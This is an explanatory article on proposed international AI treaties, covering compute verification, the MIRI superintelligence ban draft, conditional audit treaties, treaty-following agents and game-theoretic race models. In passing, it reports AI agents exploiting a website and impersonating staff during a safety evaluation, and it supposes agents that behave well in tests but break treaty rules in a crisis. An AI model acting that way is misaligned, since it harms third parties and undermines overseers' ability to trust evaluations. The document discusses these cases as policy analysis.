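# International Treaties for Large-Scale AI: Shutdown, Security, Limits on Harm and Inspection

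## What an international agreement on large-scale AI would regulate

An international agreement on large-scale AI would be a treaty binding states to common rules for the largest AI systems. No such treaty is in force. The treaty's three central requirements would be that humans can shut the systems down, that the systems are protected against theft, hacking and misuse, and that their unintended harmful effects stay within limits.

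"Large-scale" refers to the amount of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, applies the term to AI development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. The definition isn't tied to a particular chip, because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. It excludes a hospital's small image classifier, as well as a handful of people running one copy of a very capable model. The second exclusion is a real gap because, as Baker and colleagues concede, such a model may be dangerous even without mass deployment.

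### Building and running a large model

A large model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength, and training means adjusting the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first gather and clean text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers give the model examples from a narrower field or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. All the computation that sets or adjusts the weights, including in post-training, counts as the training run. The data, staff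 and chips for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, whatever the original training run cost. To deploy it, a company loads copies onto chips in one or more data centres, and each copy answers users' requests. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for download, after which nobody can recall them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI computing already went to serving users, even though a single training run needs far more computing than a single answer. A ban on new training runs would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips in use.

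### What a state can see, count or seize

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating computing power because chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, cannot be copied easily. Large installations are also easy to spot, sellers can refuse to deliver chips, operations per second are easy to measure, and very few firms can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the most complex machines the process needs, and three firms make most of the fast memory. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025.

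Each chip draws about 1,000 watts, so a large data centre needs cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which are usually visible in satellite images. Analysts estimate the chips' power use from the number and size of the cooling fans, then use that to estimate the amount of computing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei.

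The method is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its list, which favours big and recent sites, covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Its analysts often cannot learn who rents a site. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. A government with its own satellites and customs records would presumably do better than a private group, but satellites cannot show whether a site is training a model or running a chatbot.

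| Part | Can a state see it? | Can a state count it? | Can a state seize or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hard to follow singly after sale | Yes at the factory; later only with a register | Yes, or it can block the sale |
| Data centre | Yes, if it is large | Roughly, from cooling and power | Yes, on its own territory |
| Training run | Not from outside | Only with records or monitoring | Yes, by stopping the chips |
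| Weights | No | No; copies are identical | Only while no copy has left |
| Running copies | Public services, yes; internal use, no | Only from operators' records | Only on chips within its reach |

### Measuring a training run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four quantities:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here *C* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication), *N* is the number of chips, *P* is each chip's peak operations per second, *u* is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach in practice), and *t* is the time in seconds. Chips wait for memory and for one another, so utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

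Take 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That run meets Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale but is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fourteen times as much. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and is the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, could in principle finish the original 100-day run in under a day.

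An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates could not calculate the total number of operations precisely, because it also depends on utilisation and number format. The total is 2.6 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10^25 at 50%. The number format matters more. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips over the same 100 days could do nearly 7 × 10^25 operations. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI also bases its H100-equivalent on the 8-bit speed. A treaty that limited operations would need either the operators' records or an agreed way of estimating the total. The European Union, whose AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, accepts estimates from chip use within a 30% margin, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign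 code of practice*.

### The three requirements

Shutdown capability is the technical means and legal authority to stop a running AI system quickly and keep it stopped. Engineers need the legal right to cut the power, and officials who order a shutdown need to know where copies of the system are running.

Security covers theft of the weights, intrusion into the system, and misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with the system. Limits on unintended harm apply to damage that neither the developer nor the user intended.

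A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose a company can stop every copy of its model that it runs within a minute and has practised doing so, but an intruder copied the weights last month. The company can't shut down the intruder's copy. Another company might protect its model so well that nobody steals or abuses it, but the model could still damage a stranger's computers while carrying out an ordinary task. Something close to this happened in October 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another firm's safety evaluation; they reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer might also publish the weights of a translation model that never hurts anyone, but once thousands of people were running it, no one could stop all the copies if a fault came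 to light.

Some worries about AI don't fit well into any of the three. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and a treaty of this kind would deal mainly with the first two. They class job losses and the erosion of human autonomy as systemic. These come from the spread of many systems through an economy, so switching off or securing any one system would change little.

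### Why national law may fall short

A government can regulate the companies and data centres on its own territory, but it has difficulty preventing harm that starts elsewhere. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if it were not developed securely. If only one state requires its developers to take care, it still faces the same danger from systems developed in other states, and it also weakens its own industry.

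Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese lawmakers retreating from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. One American worry was that aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". Each side might accept limits if it could trust the other to keep them, though each would also have reasons to cheat.

Opponents of a treaty think national rules and competition are enough. Most of the large AI data centres that Epoch AI covers are in the United States, so American law alone reaches much of the industry. Companies whose products fail lose customers to rivals that sell safer ones. Sastry and colleagues report critics' objections that licensing large amounts of computing could shut out competitors, centralise power and let the biggest firms capture their regulator. An international licence could do the same on a larger scale. When the United States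 and Britain declined to sign a statement on AI at the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance argued that it would hurt the industry's growth.

A country can be far behind the leader and still do large-scale AI, so the argument from American dominance holds only as long as dominance is what matters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If all the site's chips could work on one run at 40% utilisation, it would still finish the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP example in about twelve days. Under competition, a company loses business over harm that its customers notice, but much less over harm to people abroad who never bought anything. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest for severe harms that cross borders, while national consumer law looks sufficient for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

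### Treaties, declarations and the work of keeping them

A treaty creates legal duties. Once a state has signed it and, usually, ratified it under its own constitution, the state is bound to the other parties, who may suspend their own obligations if it commits a serious breach. A declaration records shared views or intentions without legally binding its signatories. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI safety summit in 2023, recognised particular safety risks from the most advanced AI. Non-binding commitments can have practical results, as the same summit gave Bengio and colleagues their mandate, but no government could hold another in breach of the declaration. Company pledges are weaker still in this respect. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues describe most such initiatives as voluntary.

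To work, a binding treaty also needs verification and enforcement, which Baker and colleagues separate from the rule itself. One rule they consider would require developers to test how much their most powerful models ease access to weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back large-scale deployment while the risk is unmanageable. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to establish that the company tested the model it actually runs, that the results are genuine, and that nobody is secretly training or running another model. Enforcement is how the other parties respond to a violation, for example with sanctions or an end to chip exports. In nuclear matters, different bodies handle verification and enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide how to respond.

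Each part can fail even if the others work. Inspectors might confirm that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit, but the model could still be dangerous because the number of operations may be a poor measure of danger. No single method of checking suits all three requirements. Baker and colleagues focus on rules about models, data and code that could be checked by monitoring chips, and they do not promise to cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies. Inspectors would need to visit sites to learn whether a company's defences could prevent theft, and read statutes to learn whether a minister may lawfully order a shutdown.

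### The kinds of evidence

Draft treaties show how the three requirements could be written as clauses, but not that any government would sign them. Theoretical work, mostly game theory, can identify when states would join, comply or cheat, but its conclusions depend on the payoffs it assumes. Shutdown experiments put a particular model in a contrived situation and record what it does. They can prove that a behaviour occurs, but are poor guides to how often it would occur in ordinary use.

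Case studies of governments and companies that have tried to switch systems off include the effects of law, customers and politics, which are absent in a laboratory. However, there are few such cases, and their circumstances differ. Engineering studies estimate what a safeguard or monitoring device could do and what it would take to build. These estimates are provisional until someone builds the device and others attack it. Incident records show that a harm has happened, but not reliably how often, because they leave out whatever companies did not notice or report.

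Working inspection agencies already exist, most notably for nuclear material, and rival states have let inspectors in. How far this precedent applies to AI depends on how closely inspecting chips resembles inspecting uranium. Governments' actions show what they will accept today, though that may change quickly after a disaster. Polls measure whether the public likes the idea of a treaty, but pollsters usually don't ask what people would give up for it.

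## What the draft treaties say

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several treaties on advanced AI since 2023. Some would ban the largest training runs, while others would allow them if the developer passes an audit.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the most detailed ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods. Their agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until the risks are under control, potentially for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but puts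 different states in charge. Miotti (2023) drafted a shorter ban, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, when few people had tried to put such ideas into treaty language.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and adds a conditional treaty that would permit training above a computing threshold under strict oversight. One of the earlier proposals, the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, 2024), would set common goals first and leave detailed rules to later protocols.

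### Limits on training and chips

Under the MIRI draft, each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell beforehand which model will meet that definition, they presume that anyone who breaks the computing limits without authorisation is trying to build one. An accuser would have to prove the size of a training run but not its purpose.

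| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 FLOP up to the ban | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The limits apply to the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not avoid them by switching to 8-bit numbers. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the level at which the ban applies.

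Scher and colleagues describe the limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP). This is true only of the more compute-efficient models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. A run on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would reach the limit on its third day.

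Under the draft, each party would also have 120 days to house every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would affect some universities but hardly any hobbyists.

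Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 chips reach the lower limit in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 18\ \text{days}$$

The upper limit is a hundred times as large, so the same chips would need about five years to reach it. Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheater, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days for the lower limit and two years for the upper. A small unmonitored cluster could easily break the lower limit but would need years to break the upper one. On the faster assumptions, twenty such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could reach the upper limit in about five weeks. The draft therefore forbids owners to network small clusters past the 16-chip limit and restricts research on training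 across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

### Who is bound

The United States and China would join first and then bring in other countries. According to Scher and colleagues, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore puts countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. Members could keep their chips and buy more under supervision, while sales of AI chips to non-members would be denied by default.

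The agreement would also have to cover chip factories in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Miotti set a much lower threshold for entry into force. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so it could start quickly but might not bind either of the countries that lead in AI.

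### Shutdown, security and unintended harm

The shutdown powers in the MIRI draft apply mainly to training runs and chips. The agency could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour during training. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft also lists remote deactivation as a method the agency might use. But no article requires the operator of a permitted model, such as an existing version of ChatGPT, to be able to stop every copy quickly or to practise doing so.

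Miotti came closer to a shutdown requirement. Each state would have to write an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run or stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and test it regularly. One example in the text is withdrawing access to a model's programming interface, through which customers' software uses the model, but that would not stop copies outside the developer's control.

The MIRI draft has careful security rules to prevent leaks through inspectors, who would work under supervision and could not take storage devices out of a facility. But it sets no standard for how well a company must protect the weights of a model it is allowed to keep. An appendix recommends that governments improve the security of AI projects to prevent misuse by terrorists and rogue states, but the articles don't require it. This omission is serious because the treaty bans training larger models,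 so the best existing weights would remain among the most capable in the world and be more worth stealing. The agency could also demand checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and this would create another place to steal from.

The draft is aimed at one catastrophe and sets no limit on the unintended harm that a permitted model may do in ordinary use. The agency could test models trained under its supervision, mainly to decide whether to change the computing limits. Miotti's proposal would have required states to regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. It gives information security, risk assessment and outside audits as examples of what states might require.

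The conditional treaty covers more of the three requirements than either ban. Scholefield and colleagues propose auditing the model, the developer's information security and its governance, with the governance audits including a review of emergency procedures. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, though pausing development is different from stopping a system already running in several countries.

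### Inspectors and decision-makers

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would first give the agency all its code, an estimate of the number of operations, and supervised access to its data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check on site that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to agree in writing before training could begin. The developer could make small changes during the run if the agency had approved them beforehand.

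The two MIRI-style texts have much the same technical rules but distribute power very differently.

| | MIRI draft, 2025 | Web draft, undated | Miotti, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Left to later negotiations |
| Council | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 states, mostly by majority | None |
| Medium-sized run | Both countries' inspectors approve | Approved after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency extends | National regulation |
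| Challenge inspection | Council consensus | Council majority | Protocol still to be negotiated |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the MIRI draft, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and one country could receive up to 20 visits a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. In the web draft, five of the 15 council seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the rest go to elected parties. No single state could block a visit under that draft, though the inspected state would still have a say over who the inspectors were.

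Scher and colleagues accept the veto because they think neither country would rely on an international body. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the agency would give both of them everything it learned. This may well suit the United States and China, but a third country would be giving its developers' records to two foreign powers, either of which could refuse its training runs. It would also have no vote on amendments, which would take effect once the council agreed. The web draft requires every party to accept an amendment, or at least not object to it. It also requires the agency to keep information about declared runs internal unless the agency finds a violation.

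Majority voting gives smaller states a reason to join, but it requires the United States and China to let other states order inspections of their most sensitive sites.

### Breach and withdrawal

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspected cheating would notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. It would decide these cases by consensus too, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

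The draft's most contentious clause would let any party take "protective actions" against a member or non-member if there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They would have to be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, could come only after milder steps such as sanctions. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other parties would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the action but would not need to approve it first.

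Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so writing down the conditions makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that states use force against weapons programmes they fear, but they are weaker evidence that one nuclear power would strike another, which is the case that matters most here. The legal basis is also weak, because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers dispute whether it allows pre-emptive force.

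Miotti's text has no comparable clause. Under it, states would report suspected dangerous systems to the UN Security Council and settle their disputes peacefully.

A country could leave the MIRI agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable all its covered chip clusters and chipmaking machines. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues were thinking of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. It is difficult to imagine the United States dismantling its AI industry to comply with a treaty it had decided to leave. The draft mentions stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, but does not require them.

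If the chips are left in place, a country could also break out of the treaty quickly. The Colossus 2 data centre could in principle pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour at 40% utilisation, and repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because people find existing AI so useful.

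### Does training compute measure danger?

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review use training compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Regulation would begin at 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's draft and at 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times higher, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they call their own numbers guesses. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

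Other measures are worse than compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that architecture and training algorithms are hard to quantify, that no standard method exists for measuring the quality of training data, and that the number of parameters mostly tracks compute. Critics such as Sara Hooker reply that the link between compute and capability is an empirical regularity that may not hold.

Better algorithms are the larger problem for a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the computing needed would fall a hundredfold in

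$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take 10^22, which 16 unmonitored chips can supply in 18 days. At the same rate, it would be possible in less than six years to train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the upper limit. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The agency could keep lowering the limits, and its head could lower them with immediate effect for 30 days, but the agency would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

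Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research. The agency would keep lists of banned and controlled topics, including better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and ways to train outside monitored sites. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 research staff. They also admit that a few people with commonly available hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

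An American court might strike down the same research ban. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that government classification of AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", an order that blocks speech before publication. The First Amendment seldom permits such orders. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms too, though not model weights. The nearest American precedent is the rule that nuclear weapons data are secret from the moment anyone creates them. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested that rule in the Supreme Court.

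Training limits also don't cover what happens when a model runs. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, a method that OpenAI's o-series models made standard. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, but not longer computation at run time or better prompts. Its definitions also have no rule for adding up successive training runs on one model. Read literally, they would let a developer improve an existing model in steps of just under 10^22 FLOP without reporting any of them. Ten such steps on 16 chips would take about six months.

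Scher and colleagues mostly left out limits on running AI models because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. If a trained model could cause catastrophe merely by running, they write, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. Their judgement is now harder to defend. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty with the 2025 wording would leave that model legal to run. The numerical limits could still slow the training of larger models, but they can no longer keep dangerous capabilities out of use by themselves.

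### Conditions instead of a ban

The conditional treaty uses compute only to decide which models need a closer look. Audits then determine what happens next, though Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that audits are still immature. Small changes to a prompt can alter a test result considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

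Because the evidence is so thin, the effect of the conditional treaty depends heavily on whether regulators must prove danger or developers must prove safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that regulators must show a model to be dangerous. He notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering biology questions is different from helping a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a weapon with AI help. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a large model reaches its conclusions. Most development would continue if the burden fell on regulators, but if it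 fell on developers and the audits were honest, the treaty could amount to a ban on the largest models for some years.

National safety institutes would do the auditing, so members would not need to build an agency from scratch. Some tests require a security clearance and access to a model's weights, so an institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country. Every other member would have to trust the results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

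The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would sort systems by risk. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Risk levels defined this way don't go out of date as a FLOP count does, but someone still has to decide when a system has exceeded them.

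The convention lists nine possible protocols for settling such details. It follows the model of the UN climate convention, which set a goal and created a conference of its parties to adopt specific rules later. States can join before they agree on everything, but they may put off the hard parts for years. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour framework conventions, advise negotiators to name the protocols and set deadlines at the outset. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has a similar name, and Scholefield and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on AI.

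### Building agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey their users except when an instruction would break a designated treaty. For example, if two governments agreed not to attack each other's power grids with AI, a treaty-following agent would refuse an official's order to break into the control system of the other country's grid, but would still plan logistics or analyse trade data.

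The proposal could make monitoring less intrusive. States are reluctant to let rivals watch how they use AI, because the rivals would learn secrets. If each side could show that its agents were built to refuse prohibited acts, inspectors might not need to see every task. The proposal also addresses loopholes, since an agent pursuing a goal may find a route that the negotiators never considered. The article's preferred legal solution is to treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, so a state could not blame a violation on its software.

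The proposal covers agents that governments deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work. Private companies control most large-scale AI, so a treaty on training or data centres would still need ordinary rules for companies. The proposal also requires developers to make an agent reliably obey a text, and to prove this to a suspicious foreign government. Some companies already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification, which developers could build on. Scher and colleagues argue that present training methods cannot reliably give a model a chosen set of goals. If they are right, a treaty-following agent might refuse orders to break the treaty in tests but obey them in a crisis, and governments would again have to monitor what their rivals' agents do.

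### The costs the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Centralised chips and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think an unregulated race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

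They argue that the halt is worth these losses and dangers because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts a figure of that order and thinks the halt would work. For someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, the certain losses and the danger of war over a data centre could easily outweigh that risk. Scher and colleagues allow that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last decades because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

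Scher and colleagues also answer people who would rather adapt to AI than halt its development. They argue that defences against AI-assisted attacks may arrive after the attacks do, and that some weapons, possibly biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Others hope that AI will soon solve the safety problem itself, but Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do so and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. These are reasons to doubt the alternatives, but they don't show that a halt lasting decades would hold.

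Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They sketched a gradual route that starts with a joint promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs would follow, then joint trials of verification, and only then binding limits. In December 2026, Trager saw little hope, at least for the time being, of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI development, and proposed an international standards body instead (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of an essay from *Foreign Affairs*).

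## Theory: when states would sign, comply or cheat

Whether two rival governments would accept limits on AI depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists model such choices by giving each side a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that side, for every combination of decisions. They then look for equilibria, outcomes where neither side could do better by changing only its own decision.

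### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or speeds up and puts less effort into managing risk. The country that finishes first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

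Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's, for a low and a high value of *c*.

| Decisions | Low danger (*c* = 1) | High danger (*c* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| First races, second holds back | 7, 3 | 4, 0 |
| First holds back, second races | 3, 7 | 0, 4 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

The low-danger column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). Both therefore race and get 5, although they would each get 6 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not change this on its own, because each country would still gain by breaking it.

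The high-danger column is a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Racing against a country that holds back now pays 4, less than the 6 from joint restraint. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a joint race, since a country that holds back alone gets nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and a stag hunt when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, here 2. Three beliefs therefore matter: how much damage haste would do, how much better first place is than second, and how far haste improves the odds of winning. A government that valued second place at 8 instead of 2 would be in a stag hunt even at low danger, because the gain from racing alone would fall to 0.5.

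In a stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. This threshold is 50% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 20. Inspections can give the country that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty also needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. People can accept this reasoning and still call the race a prisoner's dilemma because they think the danger is lower or the prize is greater.

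Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country exposes everyone to the full danger, so a country facing a racer loses nothing by joining in. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tie the danger to whoever wins. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has none. They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low, their formulas give these results:

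| Rivals | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: stag hunt | Above 8.9 |
| One with an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | Above 3.6 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a big lead makes the leading country more willing to pause, and the country behind becomes the main threat to an agreement. "Pausing" there means developing with maximum safety, so a country that pauses can still win. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, no country would win the prize for decades, so the leader would give up much more than it does in the model.

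*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap never makes the disaster less likely. Racing is the stable outcome when risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when risk is moderate, and only restraint is stable when risk is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

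### When a party would comply

Once a treaty is in force, each party can compare keeping it with breaking it. Let *G* be the gain from a breach that nobody detects in time, *L* the loss if inspectors catch it, and *p* the probability of timely detection. Set the value of compliance at zero. A breach is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and a party complies when this is negative:

$$p > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

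*p* must exceed 80% if the gain is four times the loss, but only 20% if the gain is a quarter of the loss.

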